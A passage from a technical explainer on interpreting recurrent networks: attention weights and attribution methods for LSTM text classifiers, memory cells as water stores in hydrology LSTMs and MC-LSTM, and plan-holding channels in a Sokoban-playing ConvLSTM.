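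An LSTM's hidden state at a given word can depend on every word read so far, not only that word. Many text classifiers use a bidirectional LSTM, which combines one LSTM reading forwards with another reading backwards, so each state can depend on the whole text. Image heat maps have a similar problem, because a position in the last feature map can depend on pixels outside the area directly beneath it.

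### Attention weights over LSTM states

Attention avoids NV-LSTM's fixed weights by computing a new weight for each state from the text itself. A small trained network gives state t a value e_t, and the classifier computes

```
α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_s exp(e_s)        attention weight of state t
m   = Σ_t α_t h_t                    weighted average of the states
S   = w · m = Σ_t α_t (w · h_t)      score
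```

The contribution of state t is its attention weight α_t multiplied by w · h_t, but the usual heat map over the words shows only α_t. Because the attention weights are positive and add up to 1, the map seems to show each word's share of responsibility. However, a state with a large attention weight contributes nothing if w · h_t is zero, and counts against the class if w · h_t is negative.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested these heat maps on bidirectional LSTMs for text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed, and the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured how well the resulting word rankings agreed using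 Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

The attention weights agreed only weakly with the gradients. The average τ was 0.37 on IMDB movie reviews and about 0.1 on a task that separated posts about hockey from posts about baseball. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, keeping the attention, the averages rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspect that agreement was weak because the LSTM mixes information from different words. The simple encoder classified text about as well as the LSTM but did much worse at answering questions.

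Other work found the same pattern. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports that attention agreed only modestly with gradients in a bidirectional LSTM and better in a simple encoder. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention agreed better with the importance of hidden states than with that of input words in every model it tested. However, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts that Serrano and Smith altered attention weights and found that the weights often failed to identify the hidden states that mattered most.

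In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". A search found very different weights that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be mainly responsible for the same answer. Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes was an exception, because changing the weights did alter the output when the network had classified a patient as diabetic. They think this is because a few words are decisive there.

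They acknowledge that gradients and deletions are not a ground truth for judging attention. Kendall's τ also counts the order of the many unimportant words, which may be mostly noise. However, the same noise should have affected the simple encoder, and gradients and deletions usually agreed with each other much better than attention did with either.

### The reply and its tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each review, with no guarantee that any network would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep a single output number the same. Wiegreffe and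 Pinter also argue that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They proposed four tests. The first checks whether a task needs attention by fixing all the attention weights at the same value. On two news tasks this made almost no difference, so they dropped those tasks. On IMDB, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the positive class, at most 1) fell from 0.902 to 0.879. For the second test, they trained eight networks from different random starting weights to see how much attention varies from that change alone. Attention varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

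They also trained a second LSTM to give the same outputs as the first while making its attention as different as possible. Unlike the earlier search, this had to produce one network that worked for all reviews. It succeeded on IMDB, where the second network had an F1 score of 0.905 although its attention was nearly as far from the original as their measure allows (0.615 out of 0.693). *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the method on question answering and sentence inference but could not get different attention, so the result may be limited to classification.

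The remaining test checked whether the attention weights say anything about the words themselves. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that sees each word without its context, and fixed its attention to weights from various sources. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
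| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's attention helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, so ordinary training does tend to put attention on informative words. But this doesn't show that the LSTM's answer depended on those words. The last row suggests that it need not have. On IMDB, the LSTM trained to differ classified reviews as well as the original, with attention that was worse than useless as a guide to single words. It must have found the sentiment in states that belong to uninformative words. (On the anaemia task, the second LSTM's attention stayed closer to the original, which may be why it still helped.)

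The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a decision depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. Attention may still give a plausible account of the decision, but they say anyone who wants one faithful account should be cautious, given their own results.

### Making the hidden states differ

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found a simple reason why shuffled attention often changes so little, which is that the hidden states are nearly alike. In this made-up example, the class weights are (2, −1) and the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1:

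```
states                      score    score with the weights swapped
(1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2)      1.84      2.16
(1, 0)   and (0, 1)         1.70     −0.70
```

With similar states, the network gives the same answer whichever state gets most of the attention. With different ones, the answer flips.

Conicity measures how similar an LSTM's hidden states are by averaging the cosine between each state and the mean of all the states, and it is 1 if they all point the same way. LSTM states scored between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, while random vectors scored at most 0.30. The LSTM's attention also often went to unimportant parts of the text. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the text and received 28.6% of the attention.

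Two modified LSTMs were designed to lower conicity. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier states. The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary equations but adds a penalty for high conicity during training. On IMDB, the penalty lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell further on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2% with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.3% with the Orthogonal LSTM.

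In both new networks, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more. Erasing states in order of attention also changed the decision sooner on several datasets, which supports reading the weights as a ranking of the states by importance. These results don't show that each state represents the word at its position. If an LSTM stored each word one step late, its states could differ greatly from one another and the weights could rank them correctly, but every highlight would still be on the wrong word.

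Mohankumar and colleagues do have some evidence about particular words, though. They trained another program to select a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict almost as accurately. On IMDB, these words received 47% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 76% of the Diversity LSTM's. In Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell to 3.1% with the Diversity LSTM.

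They then showed 15 computer science graduates heat maps from both networks for 200 examples from each of four datasets. Three people judged each example and chose the heat map that better explained the prediction. The majority preferred the Diversity LSTM for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews, 62.2% of the sentence-inference examples, 88.4% of the paraphrase examples and 99.0% of the simple story questions. But they were judging how plausible the maps looked, and were likely to prefer a map without highlighted commas whatever the network had computed. Nobody had to predict an answer from a heat map, so we don't know whether the new maps would have helped people do that.

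### Tracing contributions back through the gates

Another approach leaves the LSTM unchanged and traces its score back through the hidden states to the words. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation for this purpose. The method starts with the output score and repeatedly divides it among the values that produced it, until every word has a share. The shares add up to the score, apart from any amounts assigned to constants in the network.

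The unit from the first LSTM example, whose cell value fell from 2 to 1.3, can illustrate one step. Suppose that the cell's share of the output score, its relevance, is 2.6:

```
                   value                  relevance
kept from before   0.9 · 2    =  1.8      2.6 ·  1.8/1.3  =  3.6
newly written      0.5 · (−1) = −0.5      2.6 · −0.5/1.3  = −1.0
cell state                       1.3                         2.6
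```

The newly written part is the product of a gate and a candidate, and there is no obvious way to divide credit between them. Arras and colleagues' preferred rule gives all of it to the candidate, on the grounds that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. The candidate's −1.0 is then split between the current word and the previous hidden state, in proportion to what each added to the sum inside the candidate. If the word supplied three quarters of that sum, it gets −0.75, and the other −0.25 goes back to the previous step along with the 3.6. In "was not good", some of the relevance at "good" can reach "not" in this way.

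Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, had proposed a different division, contextual decomposition. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits every cell state and hidden state into a part due to the phrase alone and a part that involves anything else. It splits the gates too. Suppose that the phrase is just the current word, that the candidate of −1 comes entirely from it, and that the input gate's 0.5 consists of 0.2 from the word and 0.3 from earlier words. The phrase then gets 0.2·(−1) = −0.2. The other −0.3 is an interaction between the word and its context, so it joins the 1.8 in the second part:

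```
                  total      phrase      everything else
cell state        1.3        −0.2         1.5
after tanh        0.862      −0.120       0.982
hidden state      0.086      −0.012       0.098
```

Since tanh isn't additive, the second line averages the phrase's effect when added to zero and its effect when added to everything else. The last line multiplies by the output gate, 0.1.

The parts in each line add up exactly to the score, but relevance propagation assigns all of the −0.5 to the candidate, while contextual decomposition assigns less than half of it to the word. An exact sum therefore does not show that a division is right.

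### Checking against known answers

Murdoch and colleagues compared their word scores with the weights of a logistic regression, a linear model that gives each word one fixed weight. The correlation was 0.76 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the best of the other methods reached 0.72, and 0.52 on Yelp, where the others ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. This is a reasonable check that the scores aren't nonsense, but the weights come from a different model. The LSTM was four percentage points more accurate than the regression on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, so it can't have treated words in exactly the same way.

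They also looked at phrases whose parts conflict, such as "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition scored "used to be" as strongly negative and "my favorite" as strongly positive, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. A person would agree with contextual decomposition. But the other methods may measure something different, such as how the score would change if "favorite" were missing, and nobody knows the correct score for one word inside a trained LSTM.

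Arras and colleagues built addition and subtraction tasks for which the correct relevance scores are known. The network reads a sequence of numbers and must add or subtract the two that are marked by their position in the input vector. For a − b, the relevance of the first number should rise as a increases, the relevance of the second should fall as b increases, and all the other numbers should have zero relevance. For each task, they trained 50 LSTMs with one memory cell and 17 weights each.

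On addition, relevance propagation, contextual decomposition, occlusion (setting an input to zero) and the gradient multiplied by the input all gave nearly perfect scores. On subtraction, only relevance propagation and the gradient multiplied by the input did. Contextual decomposition failed, and occlusion gave just 25% of its total relevance to the two numbers that mattered. Arras and colleagues point out that a network has to keep track of which number came first to subtract, but not to add. The LSTM in these tests had only one memory cell, and a method that fails on it is hard to trust on a network with hundreds. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, and relevance propagation itself did worse when the LSTM had more cells, possibly because the network then stored some of the numbers in its gates.

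Another of their experiments shows that a relevance rule can miss evidence that acts through a gate. In a simple game, coins count only if the player collects them after picking up a moneybag. A simplified LSTM, with no forget or output gates, learned to predict the final reward. The moneybag opened the input gate of a cell that counted coins. The rule that gives gates no relevance therefore assigned relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. Two other rules, which give the gate a share, assigned the moneybag some. But when Arras and colleagues removed words from movie reviews in order of relevance, those two rules did hardly better than a random order, while the rule that had missed the moneybag was among the best.

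So the right rule depends on what a particular network uses its gates for, which researchers have to find out separately. In the grammar network described earlier, unit 1150 seems to protect the subject's stored grammatical number mainly through the gates of other cells. The rule that assigns no relevance to gates would pass none to unit 1150 through those connections, even if the choice of verb depended heavily on them.

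## LSTM memory cells as stores of water and other conserved quantities

A river's flow depends on how much water its catchment (the area that drains into it) holds as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. Traditional hydrological models keep a running total for each of these stores. An LSTM that predicts flow from weather also carries values in its memory cells from day to day, and several studies have examined whether these values come to represent the amount of water in each store.

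### The analogy and its limits

The equations are the same as for text. In *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025), for example, the input at each step consists of weather data and fixed properties of the catchment. Each part of the cell has a counterpart in a store of water:

| Part of the LSTM | Counterpart | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate times candidate, i·g | Inflow | The amount can be negative and need not match the rainfall |
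| Forget gate times old value, f·c | Water retained | Whatever the gate removes goes nowhere |
| Output gate times tanh of the cell, o·tanh(c) | Release | The cell loses nothing when it releases a value |

The last difference is the most serious. If a cell holds 5, with its forget gate at 1, its input gate at 0 and its output gate at 0.5, it releases about 0.5 every day. After a year it still holds 5, although it has released more than 180 in total.

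Melting snow also moves water from one store to another. In an ordinary LSTM, one cell's value can fall while another's rises, but the architecture doesn't require the two changes to be equal. The network can therefore create or destroy "water", and its cells resemble stores only if training happens to make them.

### A cell that follows snow

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, looked for such cells in two American catchments, one where 56% of the precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing and one where none did. For each catchment they trained a separate LSTM with ten cells to predict each day's flow from the previous 365 days of precipitation, temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure. On later years the networks had Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies of 0.76 and 0.72. On this standard score for flow predictions, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than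 always predicting the mean flow.

The dataset had no measurements of snow or soil water, so Kratzert and colleagues compared the LSTM's memory cells with the stores in an established hydrological model. In the snowy catchment, some cells correlated strongly with the model's snow store, although the LSTM had never received snow data.

They then applied integrated gradients to the cell with the highest correlation. This method estimates each input's influence by summing gradients as the input changes gradually from a baseline, here all zeros, to its real value. Precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it, and both mattered only when the temperature was around or below freezing. The cell began to fill as temperatures fell in October 1999 and emptied as they rose again.

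This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because a cell that merely followed the calendar would not respond to precipitation only in cold weather. However, it comes from one year-long sequence and the best match among ten cells. The soil stores were harder to match to individual cells because several cells correlated with both the upper and lower stores. Correlations with the lower store, which represents groundwater, were higher in the catchment where groundwater supplies less of the flow (44% against 66%), and Kratzert and colleagues could not explain why.

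They also estimated how many past days influenced each prediction. In the snowy catchment, the number rose from under 20 in summer to about 140–150 during the spring melt, which is consistent with the network drawing on the whole winter's snow. But the number also rose in the catchment without snow, to a median of about 120 days in the wet season, so a long memory does not by itself indicate a snow store.

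*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) made a cleaner comparison by training an LSTM to reproduce flows from a hydrological model, so the true snowpack and soil water behind those flows were known. Some of the LSTM's hidden values resembled these two stores, but the paper describes the agreement as "not very high". It suggests that the LSTM may have needed much more training data, or that an ordinary LSTM may be unsuited to capturing these stores.

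### Reading soil moisture from the whole state

An LSTM can also spread one store over many cells. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) therefore used linear probes on all the cells together. They trained one LSTM with 64 cells to predict flow in 669 British catchments, then fitted a probe for soil moisture in each of four soil layers, with the same weights for every catchment. The soil moisture values came from ERA5-Land, a dataset of ground conditions that a land surface model calculates from weather records.

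The median correlation between the probe's predictions and ERA5-Land was 0.85 for the top 7 cm of soil, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 for the deepest, which reaches down to 289 cm. The probes captured changes in soil moisture much better than its level. In a catchment with unusually dry soil, the predictions rose and fell at the right times, but around the national average instead of the catchment's own. Giving the probe a separate constant for each catchment, instead of one constant for all of them, largely fixed this.

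A snow probe fitted to all 669 catchments found no snow signal, because few of them get much snow. When fitted only to the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow, it reached a median correlation of 0.84. Lees and colleagues take this to mean that the probe explains 84% of the variance in snow, but the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, about 71%.

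### What the correlations can show

High correlations are easy to get with seasonal data. Two smooth yearly cycles that peak a month apart have a correlation of 0.87, whatever causes them. Snow, temperature, evaporation and soil moisture all have yearly cycles, so a cell could correlate strongly with one of them while tracking another.

Lees and colleagues ran two controls on the soil probes. In the first, they fitted new probes to predict each catchment's soil moisture from the LSTM's state for a different catchment. In the second, they shifted the states by 180 days before fitting the probes. The correlations, with slightly different figures for the original probes than in the main results, were:

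| Soil layer | Original | State from another catchment | State shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The second control is good evidence that the probes rely on more than the season. A half-year shift inverts a regular yearly cycle, but a newly fitted probe can undo this by reversing its weights. If the probes relied only on the season, the correlations would have stayed high.

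The first control is less reassuring. Most of the correlation remained when the state came from the wrong catchment, probably because much of Britain gets similar weather at the same time. A correlation of 0.90 should therefore be compared with 0.76, not with zero.

Neither control compares the trained LSTM with an untrained one. This matters because ERA5-Land's soil moisture and the LSTM's state are both calculated from past weather. An LSTM with random weights also retains traces of its past inputs, and a linear probe might combine them into a running measure of recent rain. *MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021), discussed next, cites earlier work in which LSTMs with random weights predicted time series well once researchers had trained a linear output layer. The probe results show that the state contains information about soil moisture, but not how much of that information comes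 from learning to predict river flow.

The reference data are uncertain too. When Lees and colleagues fitted a probe to soil moisture estimates based on satellite data, the median correlation was 0.64. The median correlation between the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land was only 0.50, so the lower score may be due as much to the data as to the LSTM.

Researchers can also give the internal values a meaning in advance. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) distils an LSTM through a layer of only six values designed to be interpretable. Hoedt and colleagues instead changed the LSTM's equations so that its cells store a conserved quantity.

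### An LSTM that cannot create or lose water

The mass-conserving LSTM, or MC-LSTM, treats precipitation differently from its other inputs. Precipitation enters the cells as an amount of water, while temperature and the remaining inputs only help to set the gates. If x_t is the day's precipitation, the network computes

```
m_t = R_t c_(t-1) + i_t x_t       water before release
h_t = o_t · m_t                   water released
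c_t = (1 − o_t) · m_t             water still stored
```

The entries of the input gate i_t add up to 1, so the cells together receive exactly the day's precipitation. The matrix R_t moves water between cells, and each of its columns adds up to 1, so all the water that leaves one cell arrives in other cells. The output gate o_t then splits each cell's water into a part that leaves and a part that stays.

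In this made-up step with two cells, 10 mm of rain falls, and 30% of the water in cell 1 moves to cell 2:

```
                             cell 1   cell 2   total
stored yesterday               10       20       30
after moving water              7       23       30
after adding rain (8 + 2)      15       25       40
released (40% and 20%)          6        5       11
stored today                    9       20       29
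```

The 30 mm stored plus the 10 mm of rain equals the 11 mm released plus the 29 mm left. Hoedt and colleagues prove that this balance holds over any number of steps, for any weights. A person can therefore be certain that the network won't release more than 40 mm on this day. An ordinary LSTM has no such limit based on the rain.

Some rain evaporates instead of reaching the river. The network can account for this water by collecting it in one cell, which hydrologists call the trash cell.

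Hoedt and colleagues tested MC-LSTM on 447 catchments. Its median efficiency was 0.744, slightly below the 0.763 of an ordinary LSTM but above the 0.676 of the best traditional model. It underestimated the highest 2% of flows by a median of 14.7%, slightly less than the LSTM's 15.7%. In a smaller test on five catchments, breaking conservation in any of the three steps made the predictions worse.

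The gains were larger on tasks where the conserved quantity is known exactly. MC-LSTM and the LSTM both learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 100. On sequences of 1,000, the mean squared error was 0.009 for MC-LSTM and 0.727 for the LSTM. For a pendulum slowed by friction, where energy passes between kinetic and potential forms and gradually leaves the system, the error was 0.01 for MC-LSTM and 0.07 for the LSTM.

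The theorem establishes what the total represents, but nothing in the equations makes cell 1 snow and cell 2 groundwater. Hoedt and colleagues found that the sum of four cells followed the snow in one catchment. They report a correlation of at least 0.91 in the text and at least 0.8 beneath the plot. But the snow values came from a snow model, not from measurements, and a sum of four selected cells can match a curve more easily than a single cell chosen in advance.

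### Snow in the trash cell

In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a mass-conserving network that keeps separate stores for each 4 km square of a mountainous catchment in Colorado. They trained it on flow at two river gauges, then compared its stores with estimates of snow, which draw partly on station measurements, and of soil moisture, which draw partly on satellite data.

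Averaged over the catchment, the stored water correlated with soil moisture at up to 0.8. It correlated much less well with snow, and its wettest areas differed from those in the satellite-based data. A hydrological model's map of the same catchment also disagreed with the satellite-based map and was closer to the network's, so the mismatch may not be entirely due to errors in the network.

The trash cell was the clearest failure. Hydrologists have interpreted its outflow as evaporation and other losses, but here the outflow's monthly correlation with precipitation was above 0.9, while its relationship with simulated evaporation was weak or negative. The outflow peaked around February and almost stopped in summer, when evaporation in the mountains increased. The network accounted for all the water, but it discarded winter snow that should have stayed in the catchment until spring, so the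 label "evaporation" was wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tested a relaxed version that can add or remove water outside the normal balance. It removed water in winter and added some in May and June, when the strict version underestimated the flow. The relaxed version was more accurate at the catchment's outlet, with an efficiency of 0.81 compared with 0.76 for the strict version. It also had more channels and took a longer stretch of weather data as input, which may account for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which strict conservation reduced accuracy compared with an ordinary LSTM. One reason is that recorded precipitation may not include all the water that enters a catchment.

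The training set-up helps to explain the missing snow. For every prediction, the network starts with empty stores and processes a fixed number of days. The strict version processes 60, so its stores in June can't include snow that fell in January, and storing winter snow does little to improve its predictions. But the relaxed version processes 180 days and still did not develop a clearer snow store. Wang and colleagues suggest carrying the stores over from one prediction to the next and adding explicit equations for snow.

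### Changing the weather and the cells

A model can predict flow accurately without accounting for water correctly. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple hydrological models to the same flow record. One conserved water, while the other lost 15% of its input to a sink that didn't appear in its outputs. Their efficiencies were 0.97 and 0.93, and anything above 0.75 is very good under a widely cited guideline.

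Li and colleagues therefore developed 37 tests of whether models obey physical laws. Many of the tests run a model twice, changing one input the second time. For example, warmer air with the same rain should reduce the flow, and an extra storm should not change the flow on earlier days. An LSTM already trained for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 tests that require only its predicted runoff. Traditional models also failed some tests, passing 76% of those that could be scored for them, compared with 74% for AI models.

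These tests examine only a model's outputs, so they can't establish what a cell represents. A network could have a cell that closely tracks the amount of snow and still respond wrongly to warmer air, much as the grammar network could store the right grammatical number and choose the wrong verb form.

Testing a supposed snow cell would require changing its value. In an MC-LSTM, the test could be to add 10 mm of water to the cell in February. Conservation guarantees that the later stores and releases would together contain 10 mm more, but it doesn't determine when the water would be released. A snow store should hold the water through the cold weeks and release it in the thaw, while a groundwater store should release it slowly whatever the temperature. Kratzert and colleagues and Lees and colleagues did not alter any cells, so it remains unknown whether their networks' flow predictions depend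 on the values they identified as snow.

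## A Sokoban-playing network whose channels hold its plan

Researchers studied a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and combines feature maps, pooling and LSTM memory. They found values inside the network that seem to record its future moves, then changed those values and checked whether the moves changed, which nobody did with the supposed snow cells.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and floor squares and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

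Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network, DRC(3,3), to play Sokoban in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The levels were 10×10 squares with four boxes each, and training used model-free reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely if they led to rewards. The network had no simulator for trying out moves and no built-in search procedure, but it learned to solve 99% of new levels of the same kind.

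Guez and colleagues defined planning in terms of behaviour and tested, among other things, whether the network did better with more processing time. When they made it stand still for up to ten moves at the start of medium-difficulty levels, its performance improved by about 5%. This would be consistent with the network working out a route before moving, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also benefit from extra processing, and behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

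### A memory with the layout of the board

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, uses the LSTM equations given earlier but replaces each multiplication by a weight matrix with a convolution, written here as a star. The forget gate, for example, becomes:

```
f_t = σ(W_f ∗ x_t + U_f ∗ h_(t-1) + b_f)
```

The cell state and hidden state are therefore stacks of feature maps. With 3×3 kernels, one ring of padding and a stride of 1, a 10×10 board produces maps that are (10 + 2 − 3)/1 + 1 = 10 squares on each side, so each map has one value per board square at every step.

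DRC(3,3) has three of these layers, with 32 channels each, and makes three passes through them before every move. Because a 3×3 kernel carries information only one square at a time, the network also takes the maximum and mean of each channel over the whole board, combines them using learned weights, and feeds the result to every square in the next pass. Dense layers then turn the last hidden state into probabilities for the four possible moves.

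As in image networks, each map necessarily has the layout of the board, but a value may describe something other than the square at its position. Nine consecutive 3×3 convolutions have a receptive field 19 squares wide, which covers the whole board even from a corner, and the pooled shortcut connects distant squares after fewer convolutions.

The layout seems to help the network play. When Guez and colleagues used ordinary LSTMs without maps, the network solved only 74% of the levels. A small network of this kind also gained nothing from standing still.

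### Reading the plan with probes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained on another DRC(3,3) network. One probe took the 32 cell-state values at one square and predicted whether the agent (the player that the network controls) would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It had only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never). A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

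Both probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed something about its future moves. Giving the probes the surrounding 3×3 squares hardly helped, which supports reading the maps square by square.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the cell state at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts for the agent's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. In the first layer, it worked for a box's route in only 56.2% of attempts, while random patterns worked in 31.5%.

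Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested probes on harder, ordinary levels, using a DRC(3,3) they had trained themselves. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they shifted the network's internal values towards a different direction for a box, the move changed to match 49.3% of the time. The intervention seemed to work only when the new direction wouldn't leave the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. By the same measure, interventions using the probe for the agent's own movements succeeded only 20.7% of the time.

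The box probe also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. The plan decoded by the probe improved faster during these circles than at comparable times (0.96 points per step against 0.60, on a score out of 100). Making the agent stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. So the agent seems to walk in circles mostly because this gives the network time to improve its plan.

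### From probes to single channels

A probe can combine any channels that help it predict, including some that the network doesn't use for its moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore inspected all 96 hidden-state channels of the 2024 network by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What the values mark |
|---|---|---|
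| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future movements in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, at every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
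| No label | 21 | Nothing that the researchers could recognise |

They call the first three groups, 59 channels in all, path channels. In this made-up example, B is a box, T its target and # a wall:

```
board          box-down       box-right
. . . . .      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
. B . . .      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
. . # . .      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
. . . T .      0 0 0 0 0      0 1 1 0 0
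```

Of the two channels mapped here, the one active at the box's current square gives the direction of the next push, so the box goes down twice and then right twice.

In the real maps, some channels mark a future move with a strongly negative value. About three quarters of the 96 channels are also shifted by a square or two, so a bright value may refer to an adjacent or diagonal square. The architecture guarantees that the feature map preserves spatial order, but anyone who laid it directly over the board would misread it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore had to estimate each channel's shift and correct for it.

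A square also needs more than one arrow if two boxes will cross it in different directions. The network handles this with separate channels for moves up to about 10 steps ahead and for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. For example, one box may move right across a square before another moves down across it. The long-term down channel is active from early on, but the short-term right channel keeps the short-term down channel off, mainly by closing the down channel's input gate. Once the first box has crossed, the gate opens and the short-term down channel becomes active.

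### How a path forms

Paths start at boxes, targets and the agent. The network's first two layers have no rectifiers, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine the layers' kernels with those of a ConvLSTM gate into a single 9×9 kernel and see what it detects. For a box-left channel, this kernel activates squares to the left of a box and squares to the right of a target. As an exception, the kernel for one box-right channel starts paths only at the agent and the box.

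Other kernels then extend these beginnings. One type raises a channel's value at a square if the previous square on the path is active, and another does so if the next square is active. Here is a simplified example for a box-left channel, along a row with a box on square 7 and its target on square 1:

```
square                  1   2   3   4   5   6   7
start                   0   1   0   0   0   0   1
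after one extension     0   1   1   0   0   1   1
after two extensions    0   1   1   1   1   1   1
```

The path grows forward from the box and backward from the target until the two ends meet. Bush and colleagues had noticed this two-way growth in their probes' output. Other kernels let a path turn by carrying activity from one channel to another, such as from the box-down channel to the box-right channel. These kernels have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

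A third extension would run past the target, but channels that mark targets and the network's first layers prevent this by adding negative values there. Walls also produce negative values, which stop a path. The extension kernels copy both negative and positive values, so a negative value at a dead end also spreads back along the path and erases it, which lets another route grow in its place.

To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at a wall to be positive in one level. The path was no longer erased, and the network planned to push the box straight through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a path was fading next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions,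 which the test did not filter out.

One of those purposes is choosing between routes. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a small advantage for one direction soon becomes a large one. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but within a couple of steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

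The network then converts the box's path into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so some kernels copy the box-down path into an agent-down channel, shifted up one square. The four grid-next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square. Max-pooling then spreads that move over the whole board in the pooled-next-action channels, which the dense layers use to choose the action. Pooling discards the agent's position, but the dense layers don't need it because "down" is the same move on every square.

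### What happened when researchers changed the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues first checked which channels store the plan. Before each new computation, they set the old values of a group of channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board and its other channels. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. There are only 37 other channels, so for a fair comparison the researchers also tested 37 path channels chosen at random. This cut the share of levels solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

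This is good evidence that the plan is stored mostly in the path channels. Other channels still matter, despite the 10.5% figure. The final choice of move depends on the next-action channels, but erasing their old values has little effect because the network can recompute them from the path channels at every step.

They then changed the channels' current values to produce a different move from the one the network would have made. As in the best-case measure from 2024, a success with any alternative move counted:

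| Values changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% |

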